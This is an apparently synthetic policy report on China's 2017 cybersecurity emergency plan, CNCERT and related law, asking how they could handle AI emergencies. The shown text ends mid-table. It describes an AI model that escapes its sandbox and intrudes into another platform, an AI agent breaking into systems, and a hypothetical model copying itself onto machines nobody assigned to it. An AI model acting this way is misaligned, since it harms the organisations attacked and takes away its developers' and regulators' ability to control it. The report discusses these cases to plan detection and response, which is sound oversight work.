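# CNCERT and China's National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan as Models for AI Emergency Coordination

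## Emergency plans, computer emergency teams and the agencies behind them

China deals with serious cybersecurity incidents through a standing system of emergency plans, technical teams and government agencies. The main document is the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (the 2017 plan). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, circulated it among officials in January 2017 and published it that June. The main technical body is CNCERT, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China, which detects incidents and passes what it learns to the people who have to act.

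Officials designed this system for viruses, intrusions and network failures. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, a leadership body of the Communist Party, that China should also have monitoring, early warning and emergency response for artificial intelligence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes that call as its starting point. Much of the Chinese work on AI emergencies since then borrows from the cyber system. The question is which parts of that system would also work in an emergency that starts with an AI model.

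### What a computer emergency team does

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, receives reports of computer security incidents and helps contain them. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, jammed thousands of machines on the early internet.

Most of a CERT's work is analysis and communication. If a hospital reports malicious software on its servers, the team's analysts examine a sample, work out how it got in and look for other networks with the same infection. Then they tell the owners of those networks, the maker of the vulnerable software and often CERTs in other countries what to look for and how to remove it. A CERT usually cannot arrest or fine anyone or order a company to switch off a machine, so it depends on agencies with those legal powers. In China, CNCERT does the technical work, and CAC, which oversees CNCERT,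 coordinates the agencies that hold those powers.

### What an emergency plan is

Ministries, companies and even village committees in China write emergency plans under rules set by the State Council General Office (国务院办公厅, 2024), the secretariat of China's cabinet. The rules define a plan as a scheme that an organisation prepares in advance to respond to an emergency lawfully and quickly and keep the damage small. Plans mostly set out who commands, how officials grade an event, who reports to whom, and what actions each grade triggers.

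Emergency plans are administrative documents, and legislatures do not vote on them. For a national plan that involves several departments, the lead agency writes the draft, the Ministry of Emergency Management checks that it fits with the other plans, and the State Council (the cabinet) approves it. A plan for a single ministry's field needs only that ministry's approval. Agencies must hold a drill for each plan at least every three years and revise it when the law, the risks or a higher-ranking plan changes substantially.

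In February 2025 the Party leadership and the State Council replaced the 2005 version of the National Overall Emergency Plan, which ranks above all other emergency plans. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社) published the new text in *Party Centre and State Council Issue the National Overall Emergency Plan*. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau (上海市应急管理局, 2026) has since told the city's departments that a national round of plan revisions is under way. An agency that wanted to write AI into its plan could therefore use this round to do so this year, without waiting for a new law.

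How much legal force such a plan would have is a separate question. The legal scholar Lin Hongchao (林鸿潮, 2009) argued in *On the Nature and Effect of Emergency Plans* that plans are essentially schemes for carrying out emergency law, but that the drafters of national and provincial plans had added many rules to fill gaps in legislation. He wanted the government to turn plans above a certain rank into formal regulations, so that those rules would be lawful.

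Lin made his argument before the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which now supplies many of the missing rules for networks, along with penalties. Under Article 61, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by Georgetown University's CSET, regulators can fine a company that neglects its duty to prepare for incidents. The fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if critical information infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. That term covers networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or the public. The gap Lin described probably remains partly open for AI. Officials can write a plan for AI emergencies, but a plan alone would give them a weak basis for fining a private developer that refused to follow it.

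### The four phases

Chinese emergency management has four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for threats and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally repair the damage. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (全国人大常委会, 2024) kept these phases when it revised the *Emergency Response Law*. For a computer network, prevention includes backups and drills, and monitoring means watching for attacks and warning those at risk. Response means containing an incident. During recovery, operators restore service and investigators establish what went wrong.

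The same law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and needs emergency measures. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, which include terrorism and serious crime. The 2025 overall plan classifies cybersecurity incidents as accidents, along with industrial accidents, fires and nuclear accidents.

AI does not appear in that classification, but it does appear later in a list of more than twenty things that authorities should monitor, including the weather, plant pests, food safety and financial irregularities. Zhang and colleagues take the entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. That may be right, but two words in a long list are weak evidence for it. The overall plan puts CAC's Party-side office (the same body under a second name) in charge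 of coordinating emergencies in cybersecurity, network data security and information security, but gives no agency the lead for AI emergencies. The list of accidents does end with "and so on", so officials could classify an AI emergency as an accident.

### Who does what

Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law makes CAC responsible for overall coordination and leaves the telecoms ministry, the police and other agencies to supervise cybersecurity within their own fields. In practice, the agencies divide the work roughly as follows.

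| Body | Part in cybersecurity emergencies |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Coordinates the other agencies, draws up the national plan, organises drills, releases warnings |
| CNCERT | Detects and analyses incidents, circulates technical information, helps with containment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Supervises telecoms operators and industry; runs a national platform for reports of software vulnerabilities |
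| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Investigates cybercrime; ranks networks by the harm an attack on them would do, and supervises their protection |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Handles espionage and other threats to national security; companies must give it technical help |
| Sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance | Write and rehearse plans for their own industries and pass monitoring information upwards |
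| Provincial governments and cyberspace offices | Issue warnings, summon company heads, direct the response on the ground |

The agencies' responsibilities have shifted over time, most of all between CAC and the police. When the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, the police had been running their ranking scheme for networks for about a decade, and the law's drafters meant CAC to oversee the newer regime for critical infrastructure. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo describe the wrangling that followed in their introduction to DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020). They concluded that the MPS now "primarily owns" the protection of critical infrastructure, based on police guidelines from September 2020 that hardly mention CAC. Because the police wrote those guidelines, the scarcity of references to CAC is weaker evidence than it seems.

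More recent rules give CAC the lead again, at least on paper. In June 2026 it issued measures on assessing data security risks jointly with MIIT and the MPS. According to *Three Departments Including CAC Jointly Publish Measures on Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (Huanqiu 环球网, 2026), CAC sets up the working mechanism with the telecoms and police authorities, while sector regulators inspect companies in their own fields.

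Because of this division, a company may have to report an intrusion to several agencies. In advice to clients, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) lists the cyberspace authorities or the company's own regulator, the local police, and, where a flaw in a network product is involved, MIIT's vulnerability platform. Each report has its own deadline.

Under the overall plan, the province where an emergency happens in principle directs the response to the two most serious levels of incident, and cities and counties handle the less serious ones. The central government steps in when an event exceeds what a province can handle or crosses provincial borders. This arrangement suits earthquakes well, but a worm that spreads across the country in an afternoon has no obvious home province, and neither does an AI model that runs in several data centres at once.

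### The emergency chapter of the Cybersecurity Law

The legal core of the system is Chapter V of the Cybersecurity Law, which has eight articles on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Outside emergencies, CAC has to work with other departments to collect and analyse information about threats, and it releases warnings on behalf of all of them. It must also draw up emergency plans and hold regular drills. Regulators of critical sectors have similar duties in their own industries. Article 55 requires every plan to grade incidents by the harm they do and the area they affect, and to set out measures for each grade.

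When the risk of an incident rises, Article 56 allows departments at provincial level or above to demand information from the bodies concerned, have experts estimate how likely an incident is and how far it would reach, and warn the public. After an incident, the authorities must activate the plan immediately, investigate, and require the network's operator to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading. They can also summon the head of the company for an interview and demand changes. The strongest power, in Article 60, allows authorities to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region, with the State Council's approval, to protect national security and public order.

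Outside this chapter, every network operator must have an incident plan, and must activate it and report when an incident occurs (Article 27). Operators of critical infrastructure must also rehearse their plans (Article 36).

For AI, the most useful of these powers is probably the order to take "necessary measures". Chapter V does not mention stopping a model or cutting off its computing power, but the wording is broad. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (全国人大常委会, 2016) defined network operators in the original law as network owners, network managers and network service providers, which would include any company that offers an AI model online.

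Legislators recently amended the law without making it more explicit. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (Library of Congress, 2026) counts fourteen articles in the amendment, including a new Article 20 on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". It is in the chapter on support and promotion and places no emergency duty on developers. The emergency chapter, formerly Articles 51 to 58, was renumbered, but its substance did not change.

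### Three AI emergencies

An AI emergency is an event that an AI system causes or makes possible and that needs urgent, coordinated action beyond the organisation where it began. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The broader definition is better for a comparison with China's cyber emergency system because that system also handles small incidents, and because responders have to start before anyone knows how large an event will become.

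In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software on its own) breaks into another organisation's systems. In July 2026 a weekly bulletin from the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its models had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had intruded into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For the victim, this is like any other intrusion, with logs to examine and a crime to report. But the attacker is a program that a company is running, perhaps without knowing what the program is doing, and it may be attacking other targets at the same time. The bulletin's headline used the Chinese word for loss of control, which was a fair description of the event from OpenAI's side.

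Another case is a released model that gives someone serious help with a weapon, such as a biological one. Every server still works as its owner intended, so a CERT has no infected machine to examine and no malicious code to circulate. The 2016 law described cybersecurity as the ability to guard networks against attack, intrusion, accidents and "illegal use", and only the last comes close to this case. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. The overall plan would also bring in other agencies, since it makes the National Health Commission responsible for health emergencies and the MPS for major social security events. CAC might know the most about the model without being in charge.

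The last case is a developer that loses control of a model on its own premises, so that its staff can no longer reliably direct or stop it. For example, engineers might find that a model under test has copied itself onto machines they never assigned to it. Nobody outside the company has been harmed yet. Whether the developer has to report depends on whether this counts as an incident "endangering cybersecurity" under Article 27, and a company planning a launch has reasons to read that phrase narrowly. Yet outside help could matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies that rent out computing power watch their clusters for signs of a model replicating itself, and cut off its access to hardware if necessary. They can cut it off quickly only if the developer tells them which model to look for.

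## Grading an incident and activating a response under the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan contains the rules for grading an event and putting someone in charge of it, so whether any of these three AI emergencies would activate the national system depends first on that plan. The text CAC issued does not mention AI (中央网信办, 2017), and officials would have to fit an AI emergency into its existing categories.

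The plan was in force for more than five months before the public saw it. CAC's notice to officials is dated 10 January 2017, and *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice from USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China, dates the plan's publication to 27 June. Between those dates, the WannaCry ransomware worm reached China and the Cybersecurity Law came into force.

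### Whether the 2017 text still applies

CAC does not appear to have published a revised or replacement plan by early October 2026. It must assess the plan once a year "in principle" and revise it as circumstances require, so an assessment need not produce a new text. Local governments have continued to treat the 2017 version as current. Guangyuan city in Sichuan cited it as a basis for its own plan (广元市网络安全事件应急预案, 2022), as did Baoqing county in Heilongjiang for its September 2023 plan (宝清县网络安全事件应急预案).

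Several documents that the 2017 plan relies on have changed. It cites the old national overall plan, which is no longer in force, and takes its incident categories from a 2007 technical guide. A 2025 Beijing draft standard (政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南) refers to that guide's 2023 successor. A new cyber plan therefore looks due, and this year's national round of revisions would be an obvious time to issue one. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau told the city's departments to assess every city-level special plan more than two years old by the end of March, and to adjust their timetables as national plans change.

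A new version of the plan would probably keep the basic grading scheme. When CAC drafted a grading guide (网络安全事件分级指南) in December 2023, it repeated the 2017 criteria almost word for word and added numerical thresholds.

The 2017 plan seems to have replaced the earlier National Network and Information Security Incident Emergency Plan, although it has no clause repealing that plan. An older Shanghai plan (上海市网络与信息安全事件专项应急预案) cites the earlier national plan as its basis, whereas Shanghai Municipality (2019) cites the 2017 plan in the same place.

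### Which incidents the plan covers

A cybersecurity incident, for the purposes of the plan, has to meet two conditions. It must harm a network, an information system or the data inside it, and it must have a negative effect on society. The cause can be human action, a defect in hardware or software, or a natural disaster. An annex sorts incidents into seven categories:

- malicious programs, such as viruses, worms, Trojan horses and botnets (networks of hijacked machines);
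- network attacks, such as denial of service, backdoors, the exploitation of software flaws, and phishing;
- damage to information, meaning that someone alters, forges, leaks or steals it, or that it goes missing;
- information content, meaning the spread of prohibited material online;
- equipment faults, including failures of supporting facilities and sabotage;
- disasters;
- anything else.

Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) counted six categories, perhaps because it left out the last one.

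The plan lists information-content incidents as a category but leaves the response to a separate special plan. The annex describes them as spreading legally prohibited information, organising illegal gatherings, or stirring up sensitive issues in a way that endangers national security, social stability or the public interest. Restoring a server would not address these problems, and officials would presumably turn to censors and propaganda departments. Guangyuan's plan and Shanghai's 2019 edition contain the same exclusion, and Shanghai's also excludes incidents on classified networks. A wave of AI-generated rumours would therefore fall outside the plan, however much damage it did, unless it also harmed a network.

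Because an incident must harm a network, a system or data, the plan also excludes cases where a released model helps someone build a weapon. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems is covered, because a network attack counts regardless of who or what carries it out. A developer's loss of control over a model on its own machines is harder to classify. Officials could argue that the model has harmed the system by taking it out of its owner's control, but they would probably end up placing the incident in the "anything else" category.

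Newer lists of incident types may better suit a model that copies itself onto machines nobody assigned to it. Northwest A&F University (西北农林科技大学, 2026) adopted a plan in March 2026 that draws on a guide to classifying incidents and has categories for "abnormal behaviour" and for operations that break the rules. Judging by its name, "abnormal behaviour" seems a more natural category for such a model. Like the national plan, the university's plan leaves information-content incidents to other rules.

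### The four incident levels

Officials grade an incident as especially major, major, relatively major or general. Each of the top three levels has a test for damage to systems, a test for loss of data and a catch-all test, and an incident needs to meet only one of them.

The systems test applies to "important" networks and systems, which an annex defines as those whose work is closely tied to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. If such a system suffers widespread paralysis and can no longer do its work, the incident is especially major. If a long interruption or partial paralysis greatly reduces its capacity, the incident is major. If an interruption clearly lowers its efficiency, the incident is relatively major.

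The data test applies when state secrets, important sensitive information or key data are lost, stolen, altered or forged. The level depends on whether the resulting threat to national security and social stability is "especially serious", "serious" or "relatively serious". "Important sensitive information" covers any information that is not a state secret but whose disclosure or loss might cause one of ten kinds of harm, from damage to international relations to the infringement of trade secrets and intellectual property. The stolen parameters of a leading AI model would almost certainly qualify.

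The catch-all test applies the same three degrees to any other incident that threatens and affects national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. An incident that meets none of these tests but still poses "a certain" threat and has "a certain" effect is a general incident.

The national plan's third annex covers degrees of system loss. Guangyuan's plan has an annex with nearly the same title, which probably repeats the national wording. Under Guangyuan's annex, the size of a loss depends mainly on the cost of restoring the system and undoing the damage, and on whether the affected organisation can bear that cost. An especially serious loss is one the organisation cannot bear, a serious loss is huge but bearable, and a relatively large loss is "entirely bearable".

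This measure depends on the victim's resources as well as on the harm. A ransomware attack that would bankrupt a small water company could count as an especially serious loss, while the same damage to a large technology company would count as less serious. The measure would tend to give AI incidents low grades, because companies that can train frontier AI can generally afford to rebuild a computing cluster. The cost of restoring their servers is also a poor guide to what a model might do elsewhere.

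### What officials can measure and what they have to judge

The criteria for the four levels contain no numbers. The only figures in the plan concern round-the-clock staffing, a 30-day limit for investigations, and yearly assessments and drills.

Some of the criteria are still matters of fact. An engineer can establish whether a system has stopped, which parts have stopped, and whether someone has copied a database. But the plan does not define how long a "long" interruption is, or how much of a system has to fail before the paralysis is "widespread". The degrees of threat to national security and social stability are entirely matters of judgement, and two competent officials could easily disagree about them during the first hours of an incident, when the grade matters most.

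Shanghai's older plan was much more specific than the 2017 plan. It graded an outage as especially major if it lasted at least two hours and affected at least a million users, and as major if it lasted at least 30 minutes and affected at least 100,000. For lost or stolen data, the city used financial losses of 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million yuan as alternative thresholds for the top three levels. It is unclear whether the 2017 plan's national predecessor contained similar figures. The 2017 plan has none, but an annex to the 2025 reporting measures has since supplied national ones.

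Other fields are moving the same way. In September 2026 the National Archives Administration issued an emergency plan for accidents in archives, which uses the same four levels. Xinhua (新华社, 2026) reported that the plan defines them numerically for the first time, based on the value and quantity of the records lost. Small archives can instead use the share of their holdings lost, so an accident there can still be graded as serious. The plan also allows grading by the rarity and importance of the records and by the effect on society, which still requires judgement.

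Thresholds make grading faster and harder to manipulate, but figures such as users, hours and yuan measure only harm that has already happened. An AI model that had escaped its developer's control and harmed nobody would score zero on all of them, and only a judgement about the threat could raise its level. The data test allows for this because it depends only on the threat. The catch-all test is less clear. It describes incidents that pose an especially serious threat "、" cause especially serious effects, and the Chinese enumeration comma can mean either "and" or "or". If officials read it as "and", an escaped model would have to do serious damage before the plan's top level applied.

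### The emergency office and the command

The standing body is the National Cybersecurity Emergency Office (the emergency office), which is part of CAC. CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau does the emergency office's daily work. The emergency office coordinates between ministries and between provinces and directs the national technical support teams. Each ministry involved appoints an official of department-director rank as its contact with the office.

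For an especially major incident, the central authorities form a National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Command, which takes over leadership of the whole response, with the emergency office as its secretariat. The plan is not quite consistent about when this happens. Its chapter on organisation provides for a command "when necessary", but its chapter on response includes setting one up in the highest level of response.

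The plan also does not name the head of the command or its members. Guangyuan's version puts the city leader responsible for cyberspace affairs in command and draws the other members from the agencies in the city's joint response mechanism. At the national level, the Party's leading group for cybersecurity would presumably choose the commander when one was needed.

The plan does not name CNCERT either. It refers only to "national cybersecurity emergency technical support teams", which CAC assesses and certifies, although CNCERT does much of this work. Among other agencies, the plan names MIIT, the MPS and the state secrecy bureau, but not the MSS, although Guangyuan's plan gives the city's state security bureau a role. The vague wording on support teams could be useful for AI, because CAC could certify a laboratory that specialises in testing AI models without amending the plan.

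### The four warning colours

Warnings run from red through orange and yellow to blue, matching the four incident levels. Each colour covers incidents that have happened or may happen, so a warning can come before any damage.

Network operators monitor their own networks first. Sector regulators guide this work in their industries, provincial cyberspace offices organise it in their territory, and both send important findings to the emergency office. If a province or ministry thinks somebody needs to take precautions immediately, it must tell those concerned. If it sees a possible major or especially major incident, it must also tell the emergency office.

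A province or ministry may issue an orange, yellow or blue warning for its own territory or industry. Only the emergency office may issue a red warning, or a warning of any colour that covers several provinces, ministries or industries. A warning must state the issuer, the type of incident, the colour, the start time, the area the incident may affect, the precautions to take and the deadline for taking them. The issuer decides when to lift the warning.

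The colours place different duties on officials:

- **Red.** The emergency office organises the response, brings in experts, follows the threat and prepares to move people and equipment. The provinces and ministries concerned staff their command centres around the clock and direct the operators of networks in reducing the risk. National support teams go on standby, work out a plan for the specific threat, and check their vehicles, equipment and software.
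- **Orange.** The provinces and ministries concerned activate their own plans, assess the risk and keep the emergency office informed. The emergency office passes important developments to others. Support teams have to be reachable and have their equipment ready, but they do not go on standby.
- **Yellow and blue.** The local or departmental command centres activate their own plans and direct the response. The national plan gives the emergency office no specific task.

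The emergency office may also require provinces and ministries to start the red warning response during important national events and meetings, even without a particular threat. Key posts then keep people on duty day and night.

The warnings are probably the part of the plan that best fits an AI threat. If a developer found that a model under test could break into well-defended networks, there would be no incident yet, but officials could treat the finding as a sign that an especially major incident may happen and issue a red warning. The weakness is that the plan assigns its duties to officials, command centres and support teams. Network operators take part under official guidance, and no clause sets out what a company must do if the danger comes from its own product.

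### Response levels I to IV

The organisation where an incident happens must activate its own plan immediately, start dealing with the problem and report it. Local authorities and sector regulators organise the first measures to contain the incident, preserve evidence and assess how serious it is. If they initially assess it as major or especially major, they must inform the emergency office immediately. According to Han Kun (汉坤), the 2025 reporting measures require operators to report any incident that is relatively major or worse within four hours.

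Response level I applies to especially major incidents. The command takes charge, and the emergency office and the provinces and ministries concerned keep staff on duty 24 hours a day. The provinces and ministries also send people to work in the emergency office, check how far the incident has spread in their own areas, and carry out the command's decisions.

Level II applies to major incidents, and the province or ministry concerned decides on the response and runs it. It reports developments to the emergency office, which informs others so that they can strengthen their defences. If it needs help from another province, another ministry or the national support teams, it arranges this through the emergency office. At levels III and IV, local authorities and departments follow their own plans, and the national plan contains no further instructions.

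The plan requires a level I response to begin promptly for an especially major incident, but the sentence has no subject, so the text does not establish who confirms the grade and activates the response. The emergency office is the likely candidate, because it receives the reports and later proposes when to end the response. In a fast incident with a disputed grade, this ambiguity could delay the response.

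The text also contains hardly any technical measures. It includes no instruction to disconnect a network, block traffic or shut down a service, so officials would have to rely on the power in the Cybersecurity Law to order "necessary measures". Local plans are sometimes more practical. Under Shanghai's older plan, responders had to cut a fast-spreading incident off from the network immediately, limit its effects, then remove the cause and restore the system. Guangyuan's plan allows the authorities to requisition equipment from companies and individuals, with compensation. Requisitioned computing power might be useful in an AI emergency, for example to analyse a model's behaviour quickly.

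### Ending a response and investigating

To end a level I response, the emergency office submits a proposal to the command and, once the command approves it, informs the provinces and ministries. At level II, the province or ministry decides for itself and reports the decision to the emergency office, which tells the others. The national plan has no rule for ending level III and IV responses.

It also has no test for when an incident is over. Guangyuan's plan sets three conditions: responders have finished their work, the effects are fading, and the risk is under effective control. Officials can meet all three after a virus outbreak. But after a developer has published a dangerous model's parameters, copies remain in circulation, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify that the risk was under control. The response would either continue indefinitely or end for some other reason.

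The emergency office organises the investigation of an especially major incident with the ministries and provinces concerned, and reports upwards. The local authority or ministry investigates less serious incidents on its own, but must send the emergency office its report if the incident is major. Each report must cover the incident's cause, nature and effects, identify who was responsible, and propose improvements.

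Investigators should finish "in principle" within 30 days of the end of the response, so a long response delays the lessons. The plan does not require anyone to publish the report, and a ministry that investigates a major incident in its own industry may be examining its own supervision. Officials who conceal, delay or falsify reports, or who fail to write plans and hold drills, face disciplinary measures, or prosecution if their conduct is criminal. That threat encourages reporting, but it could also make local officials reluctant to record frankly what went wrong.

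The table sets out the whole scheme.

| Incident level | Warning colour and issuer | Response level and who runs it | Ending and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | Red; the emergency office only | I; the command, with the emergency office on duty around the clock | The command approves the end; the emergency office organises the investigation |
| Major | Orange; a province or ministry for its own area, the emergency office if several are involved | II; the province or ministry concerned | The province or ministry ends the response, investigates, and sends its report to the emergency office |
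| Relatively major | Yellow; as for orange | III; local authorities or departments, under their own plans | No national rule on ending; the local authority or department investigates |
| General | Blue; as for orange | IV; as for level III | As for relatively major incidents |

### An intrusion at a provincial hospital

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Monday, monitoring software at a large provincial hospital flags an administrator's account logging in from an unfamiliar address. Two hours later, the registration, pharmacy and imaging systems have stopped, and the screens show a ransom demand.

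The hospital has to act first, since whoever runs a network is responsible for monitoring it. Its staff activate the hospital's own plan, disconnect the infected machines, save the logs and switch to paper records. They report to the provincial health authority and the cyberspace office, and separately to the police, because the attack is a crime.

The province then has to grade the incident. The hospital's network is clearly "important" because its work affects the public interest. A strict official could call the incident especially major because the system has stopped almost everywhere and cannot do its work. Another might reply that widespread paralysis means something larger than one hospital, that doctors are still treating patients on paper, and that the hospital can afford to restore its systems from backups. That official would grade the incident major, as most probably would. If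 the attackers have also stolen patient records, the numerical thresholds that came with the 2025 measures would settle part of the disagreement.

Because the incident is graded major, the province chooses a level II response. Its command centre goes into emergency mode, sends technicians to the hospital and reports to the emergency office by the end of the morning. Other hospitals use the same remote-access software, so the province also issues an orange warning to hospitals in its territory, with a deadline for installing a fix.

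On Tuesday two hospitals in a neighbouring province report the same intruder. The first province cannot warn hospitals there, because only the emergency office can issue warnings across provincial borders. The office issues one and brings in a national support team to analyse the malicious program. If dozens of hospitals stopped working, the office would have good reason to treat the incident as especially major. The central authorities would then form the command, and the province would continue its work under the command's direction.

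In this case the outbreak stops at three hospitals. By Friday the first hospital has rebuilt its systems, and the province ends its response and informs the emergency office. The province lifts its own warning, and the emergency office decides whether to lift the wider one. Within 30 days the province completes a report and sends it to the emergency office. The report traces the intrusion to a stolen password, assigns responsibility and recommends changes.

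The scheme works reasonably well here, mainly because officials can see so much early. The hospital knows it has a problem, the damage is in one place, and everyone involved wants the systems running again. The officials' hardest task is choosing between two neighbouring grades, and a mistake does little harm because the province can start containing the intrusion under either one.

### How a county copies the plan

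The 2017 plan requires every province, ministry and organisation to write or revise its own plan to match. For example, the plan (苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案) of Cangxi, a county in Sichuan under the city of Guangyuan, follows the national one closely. It cites the national and provincial cybersecurity plans and the county's own overall emergency plan among its bases. It repeats the national definition of an incident with the words "our county" inserted, keeps the seven categories and the exclusion of information-content incidents, and copies the criteria for the four levels, including the threats to national security.

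Cangxi's officials changed the division of powers more than the definitions. In their version, the national emergency office issues red warnings, provinces issue orange, cities yellow and counties blue. This is stricter than the national plan, which allows any province or ministry to issue the three lower colours. A county office that suspects something worse than a general incident must pass the information to the city.

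The county combines relatively major and general incidents in its lowest response level, so it has three levels where the national plan has four. For an especially major incident, the provincial office activates the top level. The county then forms its own command under a county leader, with the approval of the county's Party commission for cyberspace. The county must investigate small incidents itself and help the city investigate larger ones, within the same 30 days.

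For a general or relatively major incident, a township or county department has two hours to tell the county office, which then has one hour to tell the city. These deadlines add up to the three hours that Guangyuan's own plan allows in total. But a serious incident in a township still has to pass through the county, the city and the province before it reaches Beijing, and somebody at each stage has to recognise it as serious.

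The county plan also covers matters that the national text leaves out. The propaganda department controls public statements, and no other department may release information without approval. The county's emergency office must collect and analyse reports and manage online public opinion about an incident. So although the plan formally excludes information-content incidents, the response to every other kind of incident includes controlling information.

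The table of contents of Baoqing county's plan follows the national plan's nearly heading by heading, with a section on cooperation between cities in place of the one on international cooperation. Chongqing's local financial regulator (重庆市地方金融监督管理局) kept the four levels for its own office but replaced the criterion of threat to national security with harm to its own work and the public interest. The China University of Mining and Technology (中国矿业大学) grades a failure of key network equipment as especially major if it keeps the whole campus offline for more than 36 hours. Northwest A&F University has only three levels, and it grades widespread loss of internet access across the campus as major, the highest of them.

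These adjustments are sensible for the people who use them, but the labels no longer mean what they do in the national plan. An official who receives a report of an "especially major" incident has to find out which plan the sender used before deciding whether to alert anyone in Beijing.

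## How CNCERT detects incidents and passes on what it finds

CNCERT has the main responsibility for detecting incidents on the public internet so that officials can grade them. The team looks for infected machines and hostile addresses, checks what telecoms operators and security companies send in, and advises the authorities on what to block.

### The organisation

CNCERT began work in August 2001, according to its English-language profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*. Some reference lists give September 2002, but the earlier date is better because CNCERT also gave 2001 in its entry for the annual report of APCERT (2024), the association of Asia-Pacific response teams.

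The profile, which has figures from 2021, calls CNCERT a "non-governmental non-profit" technical centre. "Non-governmental" is hard to take literally, since ministries assign CNCERT public tasks. In the entry for 2023, CNCERT described itself only as non-profit.

CNCERT has branches in all 31 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities of mainland China. Neither document gives a headcount or a budget. Some reference lists give an undated figure of 40 employees, which seems far too low for an organisation with that many branches. An outsider therefore cannot judge how many analysts CNCERT could spare for an unfamiliar problem such as a misbehaving AI model.

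### The move from MIIT to CAC

For most of its history CNCERT worked for MIIT. The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) moved the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center from MIIT to CAC's Party-side office. The plan does not mention CNCERT, but CNCERT most probably moved at the same time, since MIIT was still assigning it work in August 2017 and CAC oversees it now.

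Under the plan, MIIT kept the task of supporting the management centre's infrastructure and technical innovation. It also kept the provincial communications administrations, the local telecoms regulators, with their duties and staffing unchanged. As a result, the analysts who watch the network now answer to CAC, while the officials who can order a telecoms operator to block an address answer to MIIT. This probably makes little difference on an ordinary day, but in an emergency requests have to pass between two hierarchies.

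Some researchers associate the management centre with internet filtering, which keeps users in China from reaching certain foreign websites and sensitive content. The reform plan does not confirm this. It states that the transfer is meant to protect "national cyberspace security and interests" but does not describe the centre's work. CNCERT's profile covers detection, alerts, emergency response and testing, and mentions neither filtering nor the management centre.

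The association is plausible, because filtering on a national scale needs equipment that inspects a great deal of traffic, and CAC, which took over the centre, also regulates online content. But this evidence is circumstantial and does not show that CNCERT's own staff run the filters. The question matters for detection because an organisation with access to filtering equipment could see much more traffic than companies choose to report, though only traffic that crosses the equipment.

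### What CNCERT and its partners can see

CNCERT runs what its profile calls the "Internet Security Detection Platform", which monitors threats to critical infrastructure such as financial, industrial and mobile networks. The profile does not explain how the platform's sensors work, but Malaysia's national agency describes its own in the same APCERT volume. It runs honeypots, decoy systems that imitate a weak website so that attackers reveal their methods and leave copies of their software behind. National teams also commonly compare traffic with lists of known malicious addresses and program fingerprints.

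The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Public Internet Cybersecurity Threat Monitoring and Mitigation Measures* (2017) give a fairly complete picture of what the wider system looks for:

- addresses, domain names, links and messages that attackers use, including the machines that control botnets, and phishing websites;
- malicious programs, including viruses, Trojan horses, botnet software and malicious apps for phones;
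- weaknesses in products and services, from software flaws and backdoors to weak passwords;
- services that somebody has already broken into, including hijacked machines, leaked data and altered web pages;
- anything else that threatens cybersecurity.

Most of these threats can be described in a short entry that another organisation can use immediately, giving an address, a file or the version number of a faulty program. A telecoms operator can block a botnet's controller without understanding how the botnet works or who built it. This is a large part of why sharing threat information works.

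CNCERT gets much of its information from companies. In 2009 MIIT issued notification rules for the telecoms industry and entrusted CNCERT with collecting, analysing and publishing the information reported. The rules require companies to monitor their own networks, and an annex sets out what each kind of organisation must report.

| Who reports | What they must report, among other things |
|---|---|
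| Telecoms operators | Outages, abnormal traffic, denial-of-service attacks, malicious programs on their networks, and security problems they learn of inside important customers |
| Domain name registries and registrars | Failures of the domain name system, hijacked domains, phishing, and suspicious registrations |
| Data centres | Broken or congested links, and hosted machines that carry malicious code or take part in attacks |
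| Portals and search engines | Outages, intrusions, systems under somebody else's control, and altered or lost user data |
| Internet Society of China | Spam, and security problems that users complain about |
| CNCERT | Its own findings, the reports it receives, and information from partners at home and abroad |

The duty on data centres is the most useful of these for AI. If an AI agent attacked other organisations from a rented server, the data centre would have to report the server once it noticed the attack, even if nobody knew that a model was responsible.

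### Deadlines and thresholds in the 2009 rules

The rules separate incidents from warnings about threats that have not yet done harm, and use the same four incident levels and warning colours as the 2017 plan. The reporting deadline and the recipient depend on the level.

| Incident level or warning colour | Deadline | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Especially major or major; red or orange | Two hours | MIIT and the provincial communications administration, with a copy to CNCERT |
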